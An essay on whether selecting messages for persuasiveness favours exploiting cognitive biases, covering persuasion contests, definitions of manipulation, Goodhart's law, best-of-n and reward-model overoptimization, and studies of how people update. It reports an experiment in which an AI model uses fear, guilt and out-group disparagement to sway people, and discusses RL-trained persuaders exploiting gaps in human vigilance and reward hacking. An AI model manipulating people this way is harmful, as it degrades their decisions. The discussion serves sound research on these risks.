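# Does optimizing messages for persuasion select for exploiting cognitive biases?

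## What the question means

Message testing means writing several versions of an appeal, showing them to separate groups of people and keeping the version that does best. Advertisers, political campaigns and charities all use it. Developers of language models, the AI systems that write text, can test thousands of versions this way or train a model directly on the results. Both methods select whatever persuades the audience. Good evidence persuades people, but so can a smooth phrase, a frightening picture or a very confident tone, and it is not obvious which of these repeated testing tends to favor.

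Suppose a charity drafts twenty appeals for one cause, using only true statements and valid arguments. It shows each appeal to a few hundred people, measures how far their attitudes to giving shift, and keeps the appeal with the largest shift. The question is what the winning appeal is likely to have more of than the other nineteen. It may give better reasons to donate, or it may feature a child who seems sadder.

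In autumn 2019, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize for a philosophical argument that would get people to give money away. They chose twenty of about 100 entries and tested them in spring 2020 on about 2,500 online workers. Each worker read one argument and then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to donate. Mean donations per argument ranged from $2.22 to $3.54. A second round compared the five best arguments with a passage from a school physics text. All five raised more than the passage, with mean donations of $3.32 to $3.98 compared with $2.58. Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer won with an argument about trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. They argued that a $25 gift can prevent one case, that most parents would pay a thousand times that to save their own child's sight, and that a distant child's suffering must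 matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's.

That argument won partly by luck, since the second round showed no statistically detectable difference among the five finalists. Its text gives reasons, namely a cost figure and an argument from consistency, but it also gets readers to picture their own child going blind, which is harder to classify. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, a later test of 90 such arguments on 8,982 people, leaves the same ambiguity. It reports larger gifts when an argument mentioned children, named the specific impact of a donation, or stressed that a little money does a lot of good. A careful donor would want to know the last two. Appeals to expert authority, religion and the reader's self-interest predicted giving less well.

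The contest rules excluded stories, named individuals and vivid emotional content, so the pool had little obviously emotional material. Schwitzgebel's *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which stories were more persuasive. But *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020) found that both kinds of appeal can raise donations, so there is no basis for assuming in advance that emotional appeals work better than arguments.

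### The terms

A *persuasion metric* scores a message by its effect on an audience, measured as attitude change, clicks, money given, or how persuasive people rate it. The choice of metric can change whether a message appears to work. On donations, the trachoma argument led its nearest rival by 12 cents. Schwitzgebel also asked readers about their attitude to the text, including how convincing they found it. On a scale from −21 to +21, the trachoma argument scored 8.4, the other four finalists between 3.2 and 6.3, and the physics passage 4.7. Those four arguments had each raised donations by at least 74 cents, but their attitude scores were not significantly higher than the physics passage's.

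*Selection strength* is how hard someone optimizes the metric. Measures include the number of candidates compared and, for a trained model, the number of training steps or the distance from the starting model. Comparing twenty candidates is weak selection by the standards of current AI work.

The *evidential content* of a message is the part that gives a careful reader reason to change their mind. A *non-rational lever* is a feature, such as a rhyme or unneeded decimal places, that changes people's beliefs more than its evidential content warrants. A feature can carry some evidence and still be a lever if people give it too much weight.

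In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) offers a benchmark for how much a belief should move, which can be applied without deciding whether the claim is true. He compares a person's belief with the one they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, after seeing all the relevant public information and having enough time to think. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and would settle at 60% under those conditions. A message that pushes the reader to 80% overshoots, but it does not deceive by Tarsney's definition because it leaves them closer to 60% than they began. A message that pushes them to 95% does deceive, because it leaves them further from 60% than they began.

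His benchmark measures the outcome, but whether a message is a lever depends on how it produced that outcome. A jingle could meet the benchmark by moving someone from 30% to exactly 60%, and it would still be a lever because the tune gave them no information.

### Testing for a lever

The working test is whether a feature of a message changes belief when the evidence stays the same. An experimenter writes two versions that contain the same facts but differ in that feature, randomly assigns readers to them, and compares the results. The standard example is describing an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both figures state the same fact, so any difference in patients' choices comes from the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that some evidence suggests patients choose the operation more often when they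 hear the survival rate. A charity could test the trachoma appeal with and without a child's first name, which adds nothing about what the treatment costs or how well it works.

It is easier to count suspicious features and check whether they are associated with persuasion, but that is a different question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, most of whom discussed a policy, an investment or a health product with an AI model that was trying to sway them. In the policy conversations, the researchers counted eight manipulative cues, among them appeals to fear and to guilt. The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Rates of belief change did not detectably differ between the two groups. Appeals to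 fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group or making people doubt their surroundings was associated with more.

This result is evidence against the claim that fear always works, but it does not show that fear fails. A model may use guilt when a person is already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the guilt and the poor result. The facts were also not held constant across conversations, and the correlations were not corrected for the number of cues tested.

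Even the proper test has a weak point, because the feature may itself be evidence. If people who sound sure are right more often than people who hedge, a listener who is persuaded more by the confident version is making a sensible inference. Similarly, an exact figure suggests that somebody measured. For their cost figure, Singer and Lindauer raised a published estimate of $7.14 per treatment to $25 to be on the safe side. The exact figure would have correctly suggested that a study existed, though the round one was the more cautious claim. More generally, some psychologists argue that simple rules of thumb do better than laborious analysis under uncertainty, so relying on one doesn't prove irrationality.

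Fear is a hard case for a different reason, because it can be an appropriate response to a danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses graphic warnings about smoking, which do not seem plainly manipulative even when they give smokers no new information. It also discusses philosophical work that judges an emotion by whether it suits the situation. On that view, a warning that makes a smoker afraid of lung cancer may correct a fear that was too small. Using the same picture to sell a filter that does nothing would exploit the smoker's fear. An experimenter who finds that the frightening version of a message is more persuasive still has to ask how much fear the danger warrants.

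A confident tone is reasonable evidence for a claim as long as it depends on what the writer knows. Once a charity adopts "we are certain" because that wording scored two points higher in a test, the phrase no longer depends on anyone's certainty, and readers who trust it as before are relying on wording that is no longer evidence of what the writer knows. The same wording can therefore be good evidence in ordinary conversation and a way to exploit readers' trust in a message selected by testing, so an experiment on confidence needs to specify where the confidence came from.

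### Persuasion and manipulation

Much of the AI literature distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation using definitions from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Both definitions cover AI outputs likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits heuristics (mental shortcuts) and cognitive biases (the systematic errors those shortcuts can lead to), in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Their catalogue of persuasive techniques includes fearmongering, cherry-picking, framing a choice around a chosen reference point, and anchoring, in which an early number shifts later estimates towards it.

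They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suspect that in many cases there is no clear line, and point to the selective use of facts. Researchers studying message selection can still ask how much of a message's effect comes from its evidence and how much from everything else, without sorting whole messages into two categories.

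"Lever" is also a weaker term than "manipulation", which El-Sayed and colleagues apply only to influence that degrades people's decision-making. A rhyme that shifts belief by a point is a lever, but few people would say it degrades anyone's decision-making.

The 2024 paper's definition of manipulative *outputs* does not require intent. It is based on what an output is likely to do and by what means, which suits this case because a scoring procedure has no intentions. Many philosophers do make intention part of manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues, following up the 2024 paper, describe manipulation as "deliberately" getting round a person's capacity to reason. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations of a digital platform and keeps those that increase purchases or votes for some candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on features that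 people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise allows that AI-generated content may manipulate without anyone intending it to.

The philosopher Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, would count some such cases as actual manipulation. On his "indifference" view, influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method. A charity that keeps its top-scoring message without asking why it scored well comes close to that description, even if its staff are kind. The charity did begin with true statements and valid arguments, which shows some care for reasons, but its final choice among the twenty messages shows no such care.

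### Three versions of the thesis

The *bias-exploitation thesis* is the claim that strong selection on a persuasion metric systematically favours non-rational means of influence over good reasons. People who agree with this claim can interpret it quite differently.

The weak version of the claim is that optimizing messages for persuasion sometimes selects ones that exploit a cognitive bias. It would take one solid case to establish this, in which a winning message loses part of its lead when an experimenter removes the feature that exploits the bias and leaves the facts alone. It would be surprising if this version were false, because wording can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same, and message tests routinely compare wordings.

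The middle version is that selection reliably turns up levers. A striking example doesn't support this claim, because anyone who looks through enough tests will find one. Supporting it requires many separate rounds of selection, on different topics and with different audiences, and a comparison of winners with losers from the same pool. If fear or a confident tone helps in one campaign, has no effect in the next and backfires in a third, that counts against the middle version, though the weak one still holds.

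The strong version is that winning messages persuade more through levers than through reasons, and that this imbalance grows as selection strengthens. Jones and Bergen raise a similar worry about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for each success. The model might discover arguments that exploit gaps in people's vigilance in ways its operators could not follow. The usual theoretical support is Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. To test the strong version, a researcher has to select on the same metric at several strengths, for instance by keeping the best of 2 candidates, then of 20, then of 2,000, and track both levers and evidential content. If the winners grow more emotional but gain checkable facts even faster, and the facts account for more of the added persuasion, the strong version is false, though the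 middle one may well be true. A study at a single strength, however large, cannot establish whether the imbalance grows with selection.

### What a logical check leaves in

One safeguard is a *logical check*, a filter that rejects any candidate with a false claim, such as a fabricated statistic, or an invalid inference. It would change nothing in the charity's case, because all twenty appeals pass by construction. The winner differs from the rest only in things the filter ignores: which facts the writer chose, which came first, how much space each got, and the overall tone.

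A message can mislead without stating anything false. Tarsney describes a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group. Each report is true, and the channel never claims that the group offends at an unusual rate, but viewers conclude that it does. He also describes a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" while knowing that everyone will. A stricter filter might catch the politician by checking what a sentence implies as well as what it states. The news channel is harder to catch because the misleading impression comes from the selection of reports rather than from any one of them.

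The trachoma appeal also has a small omission, since it describes a very cheap treatment that cures the condition but doesn't mention that the cure rate in the study behind the figure was 77%. The omission is harmless here because $7.14 at a 77% success rate comes to about $9.27 per cure in 2004 prices, well under the $25 in the appeal. But a reader can't tell that from the text, and a filter that checks only the stated claims and the inferences between them would also pass an appeal whose omissions did matter.

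A filter also cannot simply ban emphasis and ordering, because every message has to put something first. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either survival or death first. A writer who makes such choices without much thought won't consistently exploit any particular bias. Selecting messages on a persuasion metric replaces those haphazard choices with whichever ones scored best. To detect the effect, a checker would have to compare what readers believe after the message with what they would believe after seeing all the relevant information. Tarsney considers that measurement for AI models and estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work.

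## What Goodhart's law predicts when attitude change is the target

Goodhart's law is the usual theoretical support for the strong version of the thesis. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

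Goodhart's law applies only when a measure can differ from the goal it stands for. If an advertiser wants to change attitudes and doesn't care how, attitude change is the goal itself, so the two differ only through measurement error. A charity that cares how it persuades people has a narrower goal, which is roughly the attitude change that comes from a message's evidential content. If it measures all the attitude change a message produces, the measure and the goal can differ even without measurement error.

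### Four ways for the measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. The simplest is the *regressional* form: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. For example, a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will end up with players whose height overstates their ability (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

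A charity that keeps the top scorer of twenty appeals is in the same position, and its gap has two parts. One is luck, since the few hundred people who read the winning appeal may have been unusually generous. If so, its score will drop when the charity tests it again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of selection to an auction, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth. The other part is a real effect on readers. If a photograph of a sad child moves one sample of readers, it will probably move the next one too. Repeating the test and recruiting more readers are the standard ways to reduce the role of luck, but they don't remove effects like the photograph's and make them easier to find.

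The *extremal* form arises when selection pushes messages into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary appeals, those with more figures may well be better informed, and readers who find them more convincing have good reason to. But few readers can weigh forty figures, so an appeal with that many may persuade them by sheer number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a similar problem with reward models, which are trained to predict a score such as people's preference between two answers. If longer answers were better in the training examples, the reward model may keep scoring longer ones higher past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

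In the *causal* form, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something that feeds into it, and breaks the measure's connection to the goal. The charity that adopts "we are certain" because the phrase tested well has done this. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions and treat selection from a fixed pool separately, so the causal form fits an editor or a training process that changes the text better than it fits a contest among finished entries.

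The *adversarial* form involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. An agency paid for each point of attitude change might recruit test readers who are easily persuaded, or repeat the survey question's wording in the appeal.

### A model with evidence and levers

The regressional form can be worked out exactly in a simple model. The effect of a message is E + B, where E is the attitude change from its evidence and B is the change from its levers, both measured in points on the attitude scale relative to the average draft. In this model, E and B vary independently from draft to draft, and each is normally distributed. The charity produces n drafts, measures their effects without error and keeps the one with the largest effect, a procedure known as *best-of-n*.

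How far the winner stands above the average depends on n and on the spread of total effects. For n draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum is 1.63 when n is 12 and 3.24 when n is 1,000. Call this number m. The next step is to split the winner's lead between E and B, and Gao and colleagues give the rule for two independent normal quantities. On average, each accounts for a share of the lead equal to its share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Writing V_E and V_B for the two variances:

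expected gain from evidence = m × V_E / √(V_E + V_B)

expected gain from levers = m × V_B / √(V_E + V_B)

The number of drafts affects only m, which multiplies both lines, so the levers' share of the gain is V_B / (V_E + V_B) however many drafts the charity compares.

If E has a standard deviation of 1 point and B has one of 0.5, their variances are 1 and 0.25. Levers then account for 20% of the total variance, and total effects have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118 points. The best of 12 drafts beats the average by 1.63 standard deviations, or 1.82 points, of which about 1.46 come from evidence and 0.36 from levers. The best of 1,000 gains 2.90 points from evidence and 0.72 from levers, so the levers' share is still 20%.

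With these numbers, the middle version of the bias-exploitation thesis is true, because winning appeals reliably use non-rational levers more than the average draft does. The strong version is false, because evidence contributes four times as much to the gain as levers do, and that ratio stays the same however strongly the charity selects. But the absolute amount of non-rational influence in the winning appeal doubles as n rises from 12 to 1,000, and a reader may care more about that than about the ratio.

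Measurement error weakens selection on evidence and levers in the same proportion. Suppose 600 people read each draft, and their answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points. Each draft's average then has an error of about 1 point. The best of 12 will show a lead of about 2.4 points, with 1.09 from luck, 1.09 from evidence and 0.27 from levers. The levers' share of the real gain is still 20%. If the charity pays for larger samples, it gets both better evidence and stronger levers.

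Even in this mild case, strong selection weakens the correlation between total effect and evidence. The correlation is 0.89 across all drafts but only 0.53 among the top 1%, because those drafts have similar totals and differ mainly in how they reached them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal distributions this correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. The winner's evidence still keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination of falling correlation and rising evidence "benign".

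The assumption that E and B are independent is doubtful. An appeal has limited room, so a paragraph about one child leaves less for cure rates, which would make E and B negatively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal case to correlated quantities. Under their formula, a correlation of −0.5 in the example above would reduce the levers' expected gain to zero, because a draft with a strong lever would usually have weaker evidence. A correlation of +0.5, which might arise if skilled writers are good at both, would raise the levers' share to 29%.

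### What a logical check does to the split

The charity could impose a strict logical check by requiring every draft to make the same approved claims and draw the same inferences from them. The drafts would then be nearly equal in evidence. If the standard deviation of E falls to 0.25 while that of B stays at 0.5, levers make up 80% of the variance, four times their previous share. The best of 12 drafts gains 0.91 points, half as much as before. Evidence contributes 0.18 points of that gain and levers contribute 0.73, double their previous 0.36.

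This happens because selection acts on whatever still varies among the drafts. In the unrestricted pool, a draft with a strong lever often lost to one with a better argument, but once the arguments are nearly equal, the draft with the strongest lever usually wins. If the small remaining differences in evidence also have a correlation of −0.8 with levers, the best of 12 drafts gets 0.18 points less from evidence than the average draft, and comparing more drafts makes the winner's evidence worse.

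A check that only sets a floor on evidence behaves differently, because it rejects drafts with too little and passes the rest. Suppose it rejects the half with the least evidence, and the charity keeps writing until 12 drafts have passed, which takes about 24 drafts. The best of those 24 would almost always pass, so the result is close to choosing the best of 24 with no check. Relative to the unfiltered average, the winner gains roughly 1.7 points from evidence and 0.4 from levers, so the levers' share of the gain stays near 20%.

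A check can also narrow the spread of levers. A made-up statistic persuades without being evidence, so its effect belongs to B, and a filter that catches it may remove a strong lever. If the strict check also cut the standard deviation of B to 0.25, the levers' share would be 50%, but their gain would be only 0.29 points, less than with no check. So whether a logical check increases non-rational influence depends on how much it narrows each component.

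Filters also let some bad candidates through, and selection can magnify these errors. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that if the bad candidates that pass a filter have a heavier upper tail of scores than the good ones, the probability of selecting a bad one approaches 1 as the number of candidates, n, grows, however rare the bad ones are.

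### When the tails differ or the evidence runs out

Normal distributions have thin tails. A draft four standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 30,000, and a draft eight above practically never does. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of wealth or book sales, where a few cases are far larger than the rest. Very strong selection picks extreme values, so its results depend largely on the tails of E and B.

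| Effects across drafts | Evidence in the winner under very strong selection | Levers' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal and independent | Keeps rising | Constant |
| Evidence has a ceiling, levers are normal | Rises to the ceiling | Approaches 100% |
| Levers have much heavier tails | Falls back to that of an average draft | Approaches 100% |
| Levers have heavier tails, heaviest where evidence is poorest | Can fall below that of an average draft | Can exceed 100% |
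| Evidence has much heavier tails | Keeps rising | Approaches zero |

The result for heavy-tailed levers comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which covers any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value among items scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. This happens because extremely high scores almost always come from a huge error, since huge true values are much rarer. In the charity's case, the top appeal would owe its place to one extremely effective lever, perhaps an insinuation that touches on a current panic, and its reasons would be no better than those of a draft picked at random. The paper also proves that if the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal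 tail does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

The winner's evidence can end up worse than average only if the two components are connected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. Strict selection then drives the goal down without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Appeals might behave a little like this if writers with few facts use drama instead. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "strong" when the goal falls to its minimum and "weak" when it stays short of its maximum. By that definition, the result of Kwa and colleagues is only weak, although the goal loses everything it had gained from selection.

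Evidence can also run out, because once a draft contains every relevant fact about trachoma, rewriting can't add more. Suppose one draft in ten contains the decisive facts, worth 2 points, the rest contain none, and B is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among 100 drafts, about ten have the facts, and the winner is whichever of those has the strongest lever. Compared with the average draft, it gains 1.8 points from evidence and about 0.75 from levers, so levers supply about 30% of the gain. With 1,000 drafts, the levers' contribution rises to 1.25 points, or 41%, and with 100,000 drafts to 1.93 points, or 52%.

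Nothing in that example is heavy-tailed. The strong version holds because the evidence stops improving while the levers keep improving. This is still benign Goodhart in Majka and El-Mhamdi's sense, because the winning message has all the available evidence. A "benign" outcome can therefore be a message that persuades mostly through levers. A ceiling on the goal does more damage when the error has a heavier tail. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine a bounded goal with an exponentially distributed error, the goal rises and then levels off. With a power-law error, which has a much heavier tail, the goal rises and then drops sharply to where it would have been with no selection.

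Heavy tails can also favour evidence. Some facts, such as a manufacturer's recall of a medicine, outweigh any phrasing. If a few drafts contain such a fact and the levers have modest effects, strong selection will pick those drafts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show for power-law distributions that when the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates approaches 1. A contest among hundreds of writers who know different things is probably closer to this case than a language model rephrasing one fact sheet.

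These results all describe limits that ordinary message testing may never get near. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, the error has a heavier tail than the goal but only 1/256 of its standard deviation, and selection becomes counterproductive only when it keeps about one candidate in four million. Attitude scales also have end points, so no effect on them can be infinitely large. In practice, the outcome depends on the shape of the tails over the range that a search can reach.

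### Selection strength and overoptimization curves

Researchers usually measure selection strength by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the distribution the generator started with. For best-of-n the standard formula, with natural logarithms, is

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.57 for best-of-12 and 5.91 for best-of-1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same text twice among the n candidates. A generator with just two equally likely outputs can move at most log 2, or 0.69, however large n is.

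The distance grows with the logarithm of n, the number of drafts, while the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only with roughly the square root of that logarithm. An 83-fold increase in drafts, from 12 to 1,000, therefore doubles the gain.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues used this distance to plot the curves that much later work on overoptimization starts from. To avoid the cost of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the stand-in's preferences between pairs of answers, and then optimized answers against the proxies, by best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and by reinforcement learning. The proxies' scores kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose to a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the distance, the best-of-n results fitted the curve d(α − βd), in which α sets the initial climb and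 β the later decline, so the peak comes at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d). Proxies trained on more data led to higher scores from the stand-in and less overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues point out that the regressional mechanism with independent normal errors can't produce such a fall, because it only slows the gain. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxies were trained on.

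Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee a peak and a decline. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n the true value can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then rise, with at most one turning point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks every candidate correctly. The outcome depends on whether selection favours the errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, show that a suitable proxy can improve outcomes if the optimizer is weak enough, even where very strong optimization of a proxy ends in catastrophe.

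The normal model also has some support as a first approximation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 candidates. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as expected when someone chooses among normal draws with limited feedback.

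For persuasion, though, these curves don't show which levers a persuader uses. A team that trains a reward model to predict attitude change has two gaps to worry about. The prediction may differ from the attitude change real readers would show, and that change may differ from what the evidence alone would have produced. The experiments by Gao and colleagues correspond to the first gap. They list a mismatch between people's judgments and what those people actually want as a further source of overoptimization, which their set-up can't capture. A persuader that overoptimizes in their sense writes messages that score well but don't move readers. Messages that exploit biases can score well and also move readers, so a perfect reward model would close the first gap but not the second. The same caution applies to the training curves of AI persuaders.

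### What has to be measured

Suppose a campaign knows from many tests that the true effects of its adverts have a variance of 1.25. The standard deviations could be 1 for evidence and 0.5 for levers, or the reverse. The distribution of scores would be the same in both cases, but levers would supply 20% of the winner's gain in the first and 80% in the second. Past tests can therefore show how widely effects vary, but separating the two components takes experiments that change the wording and hold the facts fixed.

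Tails are harder to measure, because the draft that matters may be one in ten thousand and most campaigns test a few dozen. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal, though its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. Both reward models rate the general quality of answers, so the result is weak evidence about how far the most effective persuasive technique would move a human reader.

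The effect of selection also depends on what the generator can write, since selection can only keep a message that already exists. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, in which the highest-scoring one is the least acceptable and makes up 2% of what the generator produces. Of the two common outputs, the one with the higher score is also more acceptable. Best-of-4 usually picks that one, which raises expected acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84. Best-of-100 includes the rare output 87% of the time and picks it whenever it appears, so expected acceptability drops to 0.47.

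If that output were one in a million instead, best-of-1,000 would find it only about once in a thousand runs. Reinforcement learning is less limited by how rare an output is at first. Gao and colleagues note that best-of-n searches close to the original generator, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced. A tactic that a model first uses by accident can become common after repeated rewards, and the model can then produce variations on it that the original generator would almost never have written.

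## Experiments on how people update from evidence

The best argument against the claim that optimizing for persuasion selects for exploiting biases comes from how people respond to evidence. If people change their minds mainly when they learn a relevant fact or hear a sound argument, then the most persuasive message is probably the most informative one. A charity that tested several appeals and kept the most persuasive would then be selecting for evidence, even if it never asked why that appeal worked.

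### Persuasion in parallel

Much of the support for this view comes from the political scientist Alexander Coppock. His *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) draws on 23 randomized experiments about American political opinion. In a typical one, some people read or watch a message about a policy, a control group doesn't, and both groups then answer the same question about it. Coppock compares the two groups separately among Democrats and Republicans, young and old, and other sets of people whose views may start far apart. He finds that a message moves both sides in the same direction and by similar amounts. An argument for immigration slightly raises support both among people who already favoured it and among people who opposed it, so the gap between them stays about the same.

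The effects are small. In the 2021 draft of the book, Coppock estimates that the usual effect of an opinion article, a video advert or a summary of a scientific finding is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days.

One of the experiments used a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator who was then running for president and wanted a single income tax rate of 14.5%. Coppock and two colleagues tested it on 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals, who rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among the online workers, reading the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats, and the standard errors make that difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among the professionals, support rose by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, though the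 increase for Democrats is small enough to be due to chance.

Coppock accepts such differences, though he thinks they seldom matter politically. The strong form of his hypothesis is that everyone moves by exactly the same amount, which he says is trivially easy to refute. The weak form is that a message does not move one group towards its position and another away from it.

### The rarity of backfire

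Researchers call it backfire, or backlash, when people grow surer of a claim after reading evidence against it. This would count against the optimistic view, because such people are not following the evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper reported this pattern in a 1979 study of attitudes to the death penalty, and Taber and Lodge reported it again in 2006.

In a 2019 draft, Coppock objects that neither study randomly assigned what people read. In Taber and Lodge's work on gun control, participants picked arguments from sources such as the National Rifle Association, and they tended to pick ones that suited their views. Supporters and opponents of gun control would therefore have moved further apart even if everyone had moved towards whatever they read. Redlawsk and colleagues later randomized the amount of unwelcome information people saw. Small amounts had no detectable effect, and larger amounts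 moved people towards the information.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock 2018) reports three randomized experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Guess and Coppock found no backlash, in which evidence against people's views makes them hold those views more strongly, even where it was most likely in theory. Porter and Wood also found none when they tested more than fifty corrections of false claims. Other researchers have reported cases of backlash, and Coppock allows that it has probably happened, so the evidence suggests that it is rare.

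Ruling out backfire does little to rule out biases that a persuader could exploit. People who backfire fail to update toward the evidence, whereas an exploitable bias makes them update more than the evidence warrants. An audience that never backfires could still be too easily persuaded by a confident tone.

### Vigilance

In *Not Born Yesterday*, which the Social Science Research Council summarizes, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. The idea behind the book goes back to *Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper Mercier wrote with Sperber, Clément and others. They argue that people depend heavily on what others tell them and that others sometimes mislead them, so communication stays worthwhile only if listeners can check what they hear. Listeners consider whether a claim fits what they already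 know, whether the argument for it is good, and whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards them.

If Mercier is right, a trick that works on everyone should be hard to find, and selection may have little to favor except good reasons. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that writers have exaggerated people's gullibility, but is much less convinced that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. Selection gives another reason for doubt. Even if 99 in 100 attempts fail, a campaign that tests 1,000 messages still has about ten that worked, and the failure of the other 990 does not explain why those ten succeeded.

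Vigilance also depends on cues that a writer can copy. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) lists five reasons a sensible listener might heed someone who is openly trying to persuade them. The listener may be able to verify the information, the speaker may have a reputation to lose, the two may want the same thing, the message may be easier to send when the facts are favourable, or the speaker may have committed in advance to a way of reporting. The first reason still holds when the charity chooses its message by testing, since a reader can look up a cure rate. A reader can't look up "we are certain", so trusting that phrase requires one of the other reasons, such as the charity's reputation.

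### What parallel movement leaves open

Parallel movement is weak evidence about its cause, as a small example shows. Two people read a charity's report that its eye-treatment programme works. One is initially 80% sure that it does and the other 20% sure. Both think a favourable report is 1.5 times as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies each reader's odds by 1.5. The first reader goes from 80% to 85.7% and the second from 20% to 27.3%, so they move in parallel by 5.7 and 7.3 points.

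A jingle that raised anyone's odds by half would leave the readers at the same 85.7% and 27.3% as the report did. Similar movement across groups therefore implies that whatever moved people does not depend much on their politics, but it does not show whether they responded to evidence, such as a cure rate, or to something like a catchy tune.

Coppock's 2016 dissertation presented 20 experiments in support of a Bayesian theory of persuasion, but in the 2019 draft he argues that such a theory could accommodate any effect the experiments might have found. He writes of them, "I know whether, but I don't know how". Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what people believe beforehand or how likely they think the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. He imagines a climate sceptic who gives global warming a 1% chance and thinks scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were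 real and 0.98 if it weren't. Under Bayes' rule, a report of warming raises the sceptic's belief to 1.01%.

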